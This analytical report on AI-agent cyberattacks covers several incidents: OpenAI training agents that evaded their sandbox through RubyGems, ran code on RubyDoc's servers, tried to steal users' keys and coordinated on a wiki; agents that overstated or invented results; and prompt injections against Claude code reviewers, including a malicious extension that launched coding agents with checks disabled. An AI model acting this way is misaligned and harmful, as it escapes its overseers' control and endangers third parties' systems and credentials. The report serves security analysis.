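Most of the 18 hours fell between the first four attempts, early on 28 February, and the last two, that evening. After the first four, the attacker targeted Trivy and ambient-code, and Cohen's timeline then shows no attack for about half a day. The human operator may have caused this pause, since an agent told to keep going wouldn't need one.

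### The AI reviewer that recognised the attack

The ambient-code project used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review pull requests. The attacker replaced the instruction file that Claude read before starting a review, trying to make Claude alter the project and post a fake approval. According to Cohen, Claude identified the trick within 82 seconds and posted a warning. Twelve minutes later the attacker tried again, presenting the same instructions as ordinary project policy. Claude caught that too, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

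Datadog's account contradicts Sharma's claim that this was the only defence that held. A day earlier, the attacker had planted similar instructions in two bug reports at datadog-agent, where another copy of Claude sorted the reports and ignored the instructions. The four failed attempts offer little reassurance. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, by which an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of getting at least one such trick past Opus 4.6, a newer model than the one hackerbot-claw claimed to use. Both projects had also limited what the model could do, so a successful trick would probably have achieved little.

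### Two days inside Trivy

Cohen's report has the attacker breaking into Trivy, vandalising it, deleting its releases and publishing a malicious extension in under 45 minutes on 28 February. The maintainers' audit logs give a different picture. Their original thread is gone, since an attacker deleted it during the March compromise, but Robert, in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, preserves the timeline. (Robert had started investigating when a routine installation of Trivy failed.)

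At 00:18 UTC on 27 February, an account other than hackerbot-claw opened a pull request and closed it almost at once, which was enough to start the vulnerable job. At 12:01 someone began using a stolen Trivy credential. Hackerbot-claw opened its own pull request at 03:17 the next day, and half an hour later the attacker posted a message on the project's front page boasting of the theft. At 00:14 on 1 March, an automated script began deleting the releases. The attacker then renamed the repository and put an empty one in its place. The whole attack took 48 hours. The logs are better evidence than Cohen's reconstruction because they recorded use of the stolen credential that outsiders couldn't see.

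Cohen counts 97 deleted releases, while ARMO, a cloud security company, counts 178. The deletions broke pipelines that downloaded Trivy from GitHub. Aqua Security restored the repository the same evening and published a clean version.

The malicious editor extension was potentially more serious, because it could reach people outside the project. Trivy has an extension for code editors that shows programmers security problems as they work, and the attacker published altered versions of it on Open VSX, a public extension registry. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists version 1.8.12, while OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) describes the next version as also malicious and more refined. Both versions tried to start any AI coding agents on the developer's machine with their permission checks off, and directed them to collect and send out credentials.

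The extensions were available for about 34 hours, according to Robert, and nobody has published the number of installations. The second version would have left a visible trace on each victim's GitHub account, and researchers have found none, so perhaps nobody ran it successfully. The extensions are the only part of the campaign known to have exposed a project's users to malicious software. At the other projects, the attacker got into the pipeline but isn't known to have used it to reach anyone else.

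### Testing the claim of autonomy

The claim that hackerbot-claw was autonomous spread quickly. OpenSSF (2026), an industry group for open-source security, warned of "an autonomous attack campaign" in an advisory dated 1 March, and Genkin called the bot a fully autonomous exploitation engine. The claim rested mainly on hackerbot-claw's profile, which the attacker had written. Companies selling automated defences also had some reason to favour it. Sharma co-founded one of them, StepSecurity, and argues in the same article that manual controls can't stop an automated attacker.

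Cohen, who works for the AI security company Pillar Security, made the most serious attempt to check whether an agent carried out the attacks. The case for an agent rests mainly on speed. Only 11 seconds passed between copying one project and uploading the first malicious change, and some probes lasted 59 seconds. Cohen says nobody types that fast, but Shai-Hulud was faster without any AI. Cohen explains the 11 seconds by suggesting that a person prepared the files in advance and left a script to upload them.

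Adaptation is better evidence, since a script can't rewrite a persuasive text that has just failed. The attacker did this in 12 minutes at ambient-code. At datadog-agent, the planted instructions referred to specific defences in the project's setup, so someone or something had read them first. But a person with a chatbot could have done all of this in the time available, and the actions that were too fast for a person needed no judgment.

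The amount of work doesn't settle the matter either. Datadog counted 26 posts of all kinds in about four days, which one person could easily manage. No one could scan some 47,000 repositories by hand, but ordinary scanning software could.

There are also signs of a person at work. Cohen found that someone had started 10 of the 69 recorded updates of the profile by hand, in four sessions that fell mostly in the late evening or daytime in the Americas. One of these updates came 32 seconds after an edit, as if a developer had saved a change and then tested it. The time zone is weak evidence, as Cohen acknowledges, and the maintainers' logs weaken it further because the first use of the stolen Trivy credential falls well outside those hours. Cohen also took the two bug reports at datadog-agent for decoys and counted them as evidence of human planning, but Datadog found that they were themselves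 attacks, which an agent could have written as easily as a person.

Even so, Cohen concludes that a human operator used a language model to carry out the work. On this view, the operator chose the targets and the kinds of attack and made the main decisions along the way, while the model wrote and submitted the malicious proposals and handled the quick retries. The same article opens by calling the campaign an end-to-end attack by an AI agent, which doesn't fit with a person choosing the targets.

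### The throwaway account

The first Trivy pull request is the biggest problem for the claim. It came about five hours before hackerbot-claw first attacked any project, and 27 hours before hackerbot-claw's pull request to Trivy. The account that opened it did not claim to be an AI. The account had existed since mid-January and had tried a similar attack on 27 January, against a test repository that may have been a training exercise. BoostSecurity recovered the pull request's code, which used a known method for stealing a pipeline's secrets. The company describes the method as effective but not innovative. The code last sent data out about nine minutes after the attacker uploaded it.

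The maintainers believe the same attacker was probably behind both accounts, because the country, the software and the fingerprint of the stolen credential matched in their logs. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* suggests that the throwaway account stole the credential and that hackerbot-claw then confirmed it worked. If so, the most damaging theft of the campaign happened before the supposed agent had attacked anyone, by a method that needed no AI. An agent may have run both accounts, but nothing about the throwaway account points to that.

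Hackerbot-claw's profile also listed Bitcoin and Ethereum addresses under a request to keep it running. Cohen found that neither had ever received a payment. The addresses are weak evidence of who was in control, because an agent could set up a wallet and a person posing as an agent could add one as a joke. They suggest that someone hoped to be paid, or at least wanted the account to look like a machine supporting itself.

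Genkin thinks the campaign was probably the work of a penetration tester, someone who breaks into systems to find their weaknesses, testing how well open-source projects could cope. That is compatible with Genkin's view that the bot ran by itself, since a tester could build an agent and leave it to work. The slang, the scoreboard and the harmless change at Datadog also fit. The Trivy takeover fits much less well, because a tester has no good reason to delete years of releases or publish an extension that collects strangers' credentials. Genkin called awesome-go the most damaging of the attacks, and so doesn't seem to have taken the Trivy takeover into account when suggesting a tester.

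The attacker's claims are weak evidence. In the message left at Trivy, the attacker claimed to have revoked the stolen credential to protect the project. BoostSecurity considers it highly likely that this credential was among those Aqua Security failed to replace, and that it still worked in March. If so, the claim was false, and it was one of the few that outsiders could test.

Outsiders can see what an account did and when, but a pull request looks the same whether a person, a script or an agent submitted it. To prove that an agent was in control, investigators would need records from inside the operation, such as the instructions someone gave the model, the actions it took and any approvals. The operator would have these records, and the company running the model might too. BoostSecurity names OpenClaw, an AI agent program, as the attacker's tool, but doesn't explain how it knows.

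### Placing the campaign on the scale

The pipeline attacks best fit the second step, where people approve key decisions. A person was probably present for much of the campaign, and a model probably wrote and submitted at least some of the pull requests. This placement is only moderately certain. A person with scripts and a chatbot could have produced the same public record, which would put the campaign on the first step. The third step is also possible if the manual sessions were only used to maintain the profile. There is no good evidence that the agent did everything.

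Confidence is lower still for Trivy. The decisive act was the theft of the credential, apparently carried out from an account that never claimed to be an agent, and an ordinary script deleted the releases two days later. The first step fits that part of the campaign at least as well as the second.

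## State and criminal operators who delegate to agents

Outsiders couldn't tell who made the decisions behind hackerbot-claw because they saw only what the account did in public. Investigators have more direct evidence about several other attackers. They found instructions to agents in an AI company's logs and on servers that operators left open to the internet, and Amazon used decoys to capture some agents' working memory. Most of these attackers broke into organisations directly rather than through the software supply chain, but their cases still show whether humans or agents did the work at the stages both kinds of attack share.

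### GTG-1002 and the 80 to 90%

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code for espionage. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. The company spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned the group's accounts as it found them.

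This was an intrusion campaign, not a supply-chain attack, because the group entered each victim's network separately and published nothing for others to install. But the group still had to find and exploit flaws, steal credentials and use the access, and Anthropic could see how people and the model divided that work.

The group had built a framework that broke each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a credential, and gave the jobs to several copies of Claude at once. The operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Once a person had entered a target, Claude mapped its systems, looked for flaws, wrote an exploit and tested it. It then wrote up its findings and waited for approval. People decided:

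- which organisation to attack
- whether to move from mapping a network to breaking into it
- whether to use stolen credentials to go further in
- which data to take and keep

Between these decisions Claude worked alone, often for hours. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on the task. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting its contents by intelligence value, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. Claude also worked out which stolen credentials opened which systems. In the Shai-Hulud attacks, people probably still matched credentials to systems themselves, which may be why a credential stolen from Grafana Labs went unused for 60 hours.

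Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort, but it doesn't explain how it calculated these shares. Measured by time, people's share in the two examples would be between 1% and 14%, but that leaves out building the framework, choosing targets and checking results. The percentage also depends on what counts as a unit of work, since choosing a target takes one line of typing but matters more than any of a thousand scanning requests. The list of decisions is a better measure, and it puts the campaign on the second step of the scale, where people approve key decisions.

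Anthropic also argues that the speed of the activity, at times several operations a second, proves that the model was working autonomously, but speed can't prove this, just as it couldn't for hackerbot-claw. A better sign is that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, as one would expect if it was sorting stolen files rather than advising the operators.

But Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Part of this problem is probably easy to fix, because software can automatically test whether a credential works, but checking whether a document is secret is harder.

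Outsiders can't verify much of Anthropic's account. The report names no victims and omits the technical traces, such as server addresses and malicious file fingerprints, that investigators usually publish so that others can look for the same attacker. Anthropic says it shared information with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, but that doesn't let anyone else check the 80 to 90% figure or the link to China. Other companies have since described agents that worked in much the same way for other attackers, mostly on models not made by Anthropic. Their findings make Anthropic's general account more believable but can't confirm its figures.

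### A zero-day at a university

The strongest evidence of an agent finding a new flaw by itself comes from a server that Amazon's threat intelligence team found on 10 September 2026. It was running Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents to test a network's defences. The operator had forgotten to protect it with a login, so Amazon could read the operator's instructions and the agents' output. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that the operator had supplied the addresses of servers at East Asian universities and one goal, to gain enough control of a machine to run commands on it. The agents chose each step after that.

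Most of what the agents tried failed. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, describes a campaign that began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours. The agents spent 16 of those hours, and 148 steps, on one university's database server without success. They also collected about 80 real usernames from sources such as staff directories and research papers, then spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, none of which worked.

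Then the agents reached a server running MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical images. They mapped the program and found that its file-upload feature let them write files to parts of the server that should have been off limits. They wrote the first file about 11 minutes after they began mapping. In a later session they used the same flaw to take full control of the server.

There is good evidence that this was a zero-day. Amazon searched for a fix, bug report, advisory or any earlier mention of the flaw and found none, which gave it high confidence. The project's maintainers have since fixed the flaw. On 23 November CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies three days to patch it. The attacker's identity is less certain. Amazon has moderate confidence in a link to China, based on the language of the instructions, the server's time zone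 and the choice of targets.

The 11 minutes cover only the part that worked. Specialists have known about flaws of this kind for decades, and few people had probably examined MONAI Label closely because it is a niche tool. A competent specialist could also have found the flaw, perhaps within a day, but the operator didn't need to be a specialist or, apparently, to be at the keyboard.

Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes one session in which a person did step in. The operator gave the agents a connection into a second university's network and told them to attack other machines there. Amazon believes the attacker had already used the same zero-day to break into that network. The first break-in therefore fits the third step, where people only set the goal, and the second fits somewhere between the first and second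 steps. Neither was end to end, because a person chose the universities.

This wasn't a supply-chain attack either, because the agents attacked servers running MONAI Label and didn't alter the published program. Changing the program for all its users would have required access to the project's accounts or build pipeline, and Amazon describes no attempt to get that access.

It also wasn't the first zero-day that attackers had prepared with AI. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) describes a May case in which criminals planned to use such an exploit on many victims at once. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, explained that criminals who extort their victims soon give themselves away, so they do best to use a zero-day quickly and widely. Agents that can attack many organisations in parallel would suit that plan.

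### How often delegated attacks succeed

Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to document attackers using Cairn. Similar programs such as ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI have also spread. They all connect a language model to ordinary hacking tools and let it choose the next action, so attackers no longer have to build their own framework, as GTG-1002 did.

The results vary a lot. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) covers a group that Unit 42 tracks as CL-STA-1238 and links to China with moderate confidence. The group used Cairn in 25 operations in August and September 2026, each lasting between 20 minutes and more than 50 hours. Another group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX for 11 days in October, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). In Help Net Security's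 *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026), the agent of a hacker called "knaithe" did not break into any system.

| Attacker | What the agents attacked | What the agents achieved | What people supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-1002 | About 30 organisations | A handful of intrusions | Targets and approvals |
| CL-STA-1238 | At least 19 organisations | Access or data at 10 | Targets and goals, and passwords for one target |
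| Vapor Panda | More than 200 organisations | Confirmed activity inside nine | Targets, leaked files and directions at decision points |
| knaithe | Servers running two widely used programs | No intrusions | Instructions by chat message |

These figures are only rough success rates, because the targets differed in difficulty and investigators can miss successes. Criminals' results were also uneven. The security company NorForge found more than 20 exposed Cairn servers and tied them to three financially motivated groups. The largest had run more than 1,100 attack projects. Roughly one task in ten reached its goal, and the successful ones took just under 23 hours on average. An attacker who pays a person by the hour would struggle to profit at that success rate, but failed attempts cost little with an agent.

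Another company, Gambit Security, found criminals who had used Cairn and two similar programs to break into at least 27 companies, mostly online retailers. The criminals stole more than 600,000 unexpired payment-card records. Gambit's researchers thought few human attackers would have been as patient as the agents in this kind of attack.

Unit 42 concluded from CL-STA-1238 that agents had increased the volume of attacks without making them more sophisticated. The attacks mostly exploited weak passwords, badly designed login systems and old bugs that the victims could have patched. One operator or a small team attacked 19 organisations within two weeks. If Unit 42 is right, the agents mainly saved operators the hours they used to spend trying known methods on one target after another.

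### What people still brought to the attack

The agents often started with something a person had obtained. For one supplier of chip-making equipment, CL-STA-1238's operators gave Cairn the addresses of remote-access gateways and shared passwords for several sites. Vapor Panda's operator gave an agent data copied in 2022 from a Greek government body's mail server. The data included keys that still worked, and the agent used them to read officials' mail. In one of the group's intrusions, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens (the fragments of text a model works with), but the old keys were probably what made the Greek intrusion possible.

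Kaspersky, another security company, investigated an attack on schools and universities in which people handled the break-in. They entered through a database server, looked around for about a day, and did nothing for two weeks. They then installed software that let a language model on their own server send commands to the victim's machines. Within two minutes, the model had secured its access and surveyed the first machine. It then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it took less than an hour to move to other machines, collect credentials and copy a database. The attackers controlled the network's administrator accounts three to four days after installing the agent.

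In the knaithe case, the hacker's agent looked for vulnerable servers, downloaded exploits that other people had published and tried them. In one session it found 84 exposed servers running a program for building AI applications, and judged that only one looked vulnerable. The attack failed because that server lacked a setting the exploit required. The agent then compared other published exploits and picked a different program to attack, one installed on hundreds of thousands of servers. This is one of the few cases in which an agent helped choose the target.

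Unit 42 called the result a functional end-to-end capability, but it wasn't end to end by the test used here, because the agent never gained access to any system. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand, and three of those attacks succeeded. The agent exposed the operation by misconfiguring a file server, which let Unit 42 read everything.

### Agents' memory captured by decoys

CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reports that between 3 October and 5 November 2026 the company's decoys (fake systems set up to be attacked) received requests from ARTEX agents that included the agents' working memory from real campaigns. Greig adds that attackers were using ARTEX for credential theft aimed at AI models and for campaigns against cryptocurrency exchanges. Working memory is better evidence than instructions because it contains the agent's own account of what it has done. That account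 still needs checking, since Claude sometimes invented results for GTG-1002.

### Agents in the ConnectWise attack

One of these operations was a supply-chain attack. ConnectWise sells software for managing computer systems, often to firms that look after other companies' IT. Some of its cloud applications have standing permission to act inside customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. In October 2026 attackers gained control of the identities of several of these applications and used them to sign in to customers' accounts. They didn't need to publish a malicious package because the customers already trusted the applications.

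Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a China-aligned group that used ARTEX agents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments. At some of the organisations it had attacked since September, it gained privileged access in less than three hours.

It isn't clear how much of this the agents did. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* notes that nobody has established how the attackers stole the ConnectWise credentials, the step that made the rest possible. The group's automated password guessing failed in all of its more than 151,000 attempts. (Infosecurity Magazine gives 2,900 attempts a minute as the speed of the customer sign-ins, but Tom's Hardware, in a more detailed account, gives it as the peak of the failed guessing.) The successful sign-ins used the stolen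 credentials. The security company Huntress saw them move through customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and interpreted this as a script working through a list.

Agents could have contributed more after the attackers got in. In some customers' environments, the attackers explored the network, planted new credentials and gave themselves higher privileges, which all require some adaptation to each customer. By 17 October, Huntress had seen successful sign-ins in more than 300 environments. ConnectWise, which had noticed suspicious activity two days earlier, then took three cloud services offline. It began restoring its backup service on 22 October and had found no sign that the attackers had reached customers' backups.

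People probably chose ConnectWise, but the public evidence doesn't establish who decided what happened after that, so the attack could belong on the second or third step of the scale. Agent involvement is most plausible in spreading to customers and using the access, though a script could have done much of the spreading.

### Models that write the malware

Other attackers have used models mainly to produce malicious code. In May 2026 Sophos, a security company, found an attacker running about a dozen agents inside a customer's network. According to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), the agents wrote malware, tested it against three companies' security products and improved it after each round. They produced nearly 80 modules, some of which could avoid detection. The operator later used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware. The agents did the work of a small development team, but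 the operator still decided to attack and apparently carried out the attack.

ReversingLabs, a malware analysis company, attributes a campaign it calls PromptMink to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea that publishes malicious packages containing AI-generated code to package registries. One package posed as a data-checking tool while it collected secrets, and it gave the attackers access to victims' cryptocurrency wallets. In the same campaign, a coding agent helped add a malicious package to a cryptocurrency project. The change, made on 28 February, lists Claude Opus as a co-author. Attackers have faked such labels before, but even if this one is genuine, the agent was working on the project that received the malware and wasn't running the campaign.

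In *Mapping The Contagious Trader Delivery Network*, Alessandra Rizzo of the security company Panther traced over 50 malicious packages, from PromptMink and two related malware families, to more than 100 GitHub repositories. The attackers published the packages under more than 30 throwaway identities and promoted the projects on social media. They targeted developers who build tools for particular cryptocurrency and prediction markets. The evidence of AI concerns the code, so people apparently still chose the victims, ran the false identities and did the promotion. A language model could help with much of this work, which is mostly writing, but the campaign would still be on the first step of the scale.

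MeriTalk reports that on 29 July 2026 Amazon linked the compromises of four npm packages (axios, debug, chalk and typo-crypto) to a single North Korean group. In *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, AWS adds that generative AI is already changing what malicious packages look like, and that attackers have begun to probe AI systems that work with code.

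In September 2025, attackers altered debug, chalk and other packages after a maintainer fell for a phishing email. The axios attack in March 2026 also began with deceiving a maintainer. These deceptions gave the attackers access to packages with hundreds of millions of downloads a week, while the dozens of new packages that Rizzo traced could reach victims only one project at a time. Models have made malicious packages easier to write and vary, but that was already among the easiest parts of the attack. The North Korean group's biggest successes depended on winning a maintainer's trust, and there is no public evidence that it has delegated this to an agent.

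## The mass publication of packages on RubyGems

On 11 May 2026, the day the Mini Shai-Hulud worm hit TanStack, newly created accounts began flooding RubyGems, Ruby's package registry, with junk packages. The next day the registry stopped accepting new users. Security companies thought the flood was a hostile campaign, but found it puzzling. Four months later, researchers traced the packages to OpenAI's own agents, which were supposed to be doing ordinary research.

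### What people saw in May

Mend, the security company that protects RubyGems, flagged more than 120 malicious packages on the first day. Maciej Mensfeld, who works for Mend and is on the registry's security team, announced "a major malicious attack" on 12 May. Mensfeld wrote that most of the packages targeted the registry itself and some carried exploits. The Hacker News reported that nobody yet knew who was behind the attack.

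The maintainers first called the mass publication a DDoS attack (an attempt to overwhelm a service with traffic), then spam. According to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* (2026), bot accounts had published more than 500 junk packages. The attackers had also tried to extract data and to plant code in the registry's web pages that would run in visitors' browsers. But they hadn't altered any existing package, and existing users could still install and publish. Mensfeld suspected that the packages were meant to hide something more sophisticated, but admitted having no proof.

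The flood had stopped by 13 May. The team kept sign-ups closed until 16 May, while it tightened the limits on creating accounts.

Socket, another security company, then looked inside more than 150 of the packages and found pages copied from UK councils' websites. It named the campaign GemStuffer (Ruby packages are called gems) and treated the registry as a channel for smuggling data out of somewhere. But the data was already public. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) repeats the site's own comment from May, that the attackers' goals weren't clear for exactly this reason. (RCE, or remote code execution, means running one's own code on someone else's machine.)

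Without full information, some companies assumed a familiar kind of attacker was responsible. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) described adversaries running an active supply-chain campaign and warned of possible backdoors in companies' internal software. It thought they might be using the registry to store collected data or pass on commands, because networks that block unknown addresses often trust a well-known registry. This was a good guess about the method, but the restricted network was apparently OpenAI's, and the agents were bringing public data into it.

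### Agents on a German wiki

The explanation began with a different website, DseWiki, a little-used German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, were searching the internet for signs of agents acting without permission. Reuters reports that they found more than 15,000 edits by agents on the wiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks, posted under 3,700 names the agents gave themselves.

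The agents had turned the wiki into a message board, where they asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. Ars Technica thought they were probably being tested on their hacking ability. The researchers describe a timed web research task, which better fits the public documents the agents were seeking. When a moderator deleted pages, the agents reportedly created backups (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1668*).

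OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own but disputed the word "hacking". Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board* reports, citing Reuters' sources, that the company had known about the wiki for weeks without making it public. A spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that the company hadn't been in touch. He added that DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up, but that people shouldn't blame the AI for doing what its makers built it to do. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, asked whether the episode proved the need for mandatory rather than voluntary requirements for AI companies.

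The researchers published their wiki findings on 4 September. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers immediately began looking for other affected sites. One volunteer, the independent AI researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, was the first to notice that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems.

### The case for OpenAI's agents

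A week after the wiki report, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributed the May flood of packages to a group of agents working inside OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal covered the findings first. The researchers had talked to the people who run RubyGems and its documentation service, but based their analysis entirely on the published packages. They couldn't see the agents' instructions or reasoning, and say they don't know why the agents chose this strategy.

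Their timeline shows that the activity lasted much longer than the two days that drew attention in May. The wiki dates come from tbreak (2026).

| Date in 2026 | RubyGems | German wikis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 May | First package from the agents | |
| 8 May | First package with "oai" in its name | |
| 11–12 May | More than 2,000 packages | First attempt to edit, on 11 May |
| 24 May | | First successful edit |
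| 26–27 May | Five more packages | |
| June | 83 more packages, on 18 June | Sharp rise in activity |

The most visible clue was that hundreds of the packages' names contained "oai". Fifteen packages gave "oai" as their author, and one listed a contact email address beginning with "openai". These labels prove little by themselves, because anyone could have added them, and the attackers in the SAP and TanStack cases had falsely labelled their malicious changes as Claude's work. But a hoaxer would presumably have wanted someone to notice, and no hoaxer came forward to point out the label in the following months.

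The researchers also ran some of the packages through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which rated them 100% AI-generated. This is evidence that a model wrote the packages, but Kitts and colleagues accept that it doesn't show whose model it was.

The similarities to the wiki are better evidence. The June packages targeted 49 of the files that the wiki agents had looked for. The May packages targeted different but similar files, mostly from UK councils. The wiki agents had also made heavy use of an online service for fetching web pages, which 1,397 packages mentioned. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found this overlap the most convincing evidence, because OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

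However, the overlap is stronger for June than for May. The 49 shared files connect the wiki agents to a batch of 83 packages in June. The links to the May flood of more than 2,000 packages are a public fetching service that anyone can use, similar subject matter and the date, since agents first tried to edit the wikis on the day the flood began. Together with the names, this evidence would have made a good circumstantial case even if OpenAI had said nothing.

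### Confirmation from OpenAI

In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". It said it would keep investigating as part of a wider review of its agents' actions during training and evaluation. La Opinión's *OpenAI suma otro incidente de seguridad tras el ataque de sus agentes* (2026) reports that the events took place during a training run and that OpenAI was reviewing them together with RubyGems.

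Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had asked the agents to fill in spreadsheets and write reports. The agents created accounts on RubyGems every two to three minutes and used the registry as a makeshift web browser.

The statement establishes whose agents they were, but it omits the number of packages and the more serious findings, that the agents ran code on another service's machines and tried to steal users' keys.

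RubyGems was more cautious than the researchers. Dünya's *OpenAI ajanları sınırı aştı 500’den fazla zararlı paket kaldırıldı*, from a Turkish newspaper, reports that the registry didn't consider its own data sufficient to prove that AI agents had made the packages. This doesn't contradict OpenAI, because a registry sees only accounts and files, much as outsiders did with hackerbot-claw. (One article, TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*, wrongly credits the researchers' report to RubyGems.)

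Sources disagree on how many packages were published. RubyGems says it removed more than 500, while Kitts and colleagues count more than 2,000. Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* describes thousands of accounts pushing tens of thousands of packages within 24 hours. That is hard to reconcile with the Journal's rate of one new account every two minutes, which would produce only 720 accounts in a day. Perhaps Mend included uploads that the registry blocked, or spam from someone else.

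### How RubyDoc came to run the agents' code

RubyDoc.info automatically builds documentation pages for packages on RubyGems by downloading the packages and processing them on its own servers. The tool that builds the pages lets a package supply code to help build them, so a stranger who published a package could get the service to run that code. Heaton (2026) reports in *AI agents attacked RubyGems, and nobody noticed for months* that Aaron Patterson, a core contributor to Ruby, examined the code and confirmed this.

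The tool worked as designed. The weakness was that it ran automatically on packages from anyone, much like the mistake in the build pipelines that hackerbot-claw attacked. Publishing the package was enough, and nobody had to install it.

The agents visited websites through RubyDoc's servers. *Агентов OpenAI связали с атакой на RubyGems* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Хакер, says that the code collected meeting calendars, agendas and other documents from the websites of the London boroughs of Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark, then published them on RubyGems in new packages. In June the agents tried to get a data file from the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

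TechRadar wondered why the agents went to this trouble for documents that anyone can download. The agents probably couldn't download them directly. OpenAI was running them without full internet access, and sandboxes for programming work often leave a route open to package registries, because most software needs packages. If these sandboxes did, an agent could have sent a request out as one package and received a web page back as another. Engadget notes that it isn't clear how the agents could reach RubyGems, and a route for downloading packages wouldn't by itself explain how they published any. In the same period, the agents were leaving messages for each other in OpenAI's internal package store.

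The packages' names suggest a lot of trial and error. Many include words such as "test", "proxy" or "fetch", and long runs differ only in a number or the name of the tool being tried. The agents also got past the registry's check on new accounts and tried to use another registry feature as storage.

Files had names like "hack", "evil" and "exploit", and one code comment described the program as a "malicious crawler" for Southwark council's documents. This wording is weak evidence about whether the agents recognised that they were doing something wrong, because security researchers use the same vocabulary in harmless test code, and a model trained on such code will tend to reproduce it. The agents' written reasoning might show more, but OpenAI holds those records.

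### The attempt to steal users' keys

The agents also tried to steal other people's publishing credentials, which could have done much more harm than the flood of packages. On 12 May, they used some packages to try to exploit a flaw in how the RubyGems server stored temporary copies of its responses. Under certain conditions, the flaw could cause the server to send one user's key to another.

The flaw was a zero-day when the agents tried to use it. People discovered it independently in July, and RubyGems published an advisory on 22 July, ten weeks after the agents' attempt. The attempt came almost four months before the Cairn agents' successful zero-day attack on a university. The Cairn agents' operator had asked for a break-in, but OpenAI's description of its agents' tasks includes no such request.

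The RubyGems team told the researchers that the method could have worked only if a user with the right version of RubyGems had logged in within an hour of the attack, through the right registry server. The team reviewed its records extensively and found no evidence that anyone had ever obtained a key this way, but Kitts and colleagues can't rule it out entirely.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows why the agents sought the keys. One possible reason is that the registry closed sign-ups on the same day, and another user's key would have let an agent keep publishing without a new account. A stolen key would also have let an agent release altered versions of packages already in use.

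Mensfeld's hunch in May was therefore partly right. The mass-published packages did include something more sophisticated, but there is no sign that the agents published the junk packages to hide it.

### An attack that no person intended

The RubyGems events belong on the fourth step of the scale, where no person intended an attack. They closely resemble the market researcher's unintended burglary. OpenAI wanted spreadsheets and reports, and the agents chose a method that involved running code on a stranger's servers.

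Only the attack on RubyDoc fits the narrow definition of a supply-chain attack. RubyDoc trusted packages from the registry, and it automatically downloaded and processed one that an agent had prepared, which gave the agent use of its servers. The junk packages weren't disguised as popular ones, and the agents don't seem to have wanted developers to install them.

The compromise of RubyDoc probably also meets the end-to-end test, which the cases in the previous sections did not. As far as outsiders can tell, the agents picked the service, worked out how to run code on it, published the packages and used the access, with no person acting in between. But this was an easy supply-chain attack, because the agents didn't have to deceive a maintainer, steal a credential, stay hidden or keep control of a machine for long. A competent person who knew the documentation tool could have done the same,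 perhaps in an afternoon.

Ordinary software could also have published this many packages. More than 2,000 in two days is a little over 40 an hour, far fewer than the Mini Shai-Hulud worms published without any agent. A script can easily register accounts and upload files, but it couldn't have started with a request for council documents and chosen a documentation server as the way to get them.

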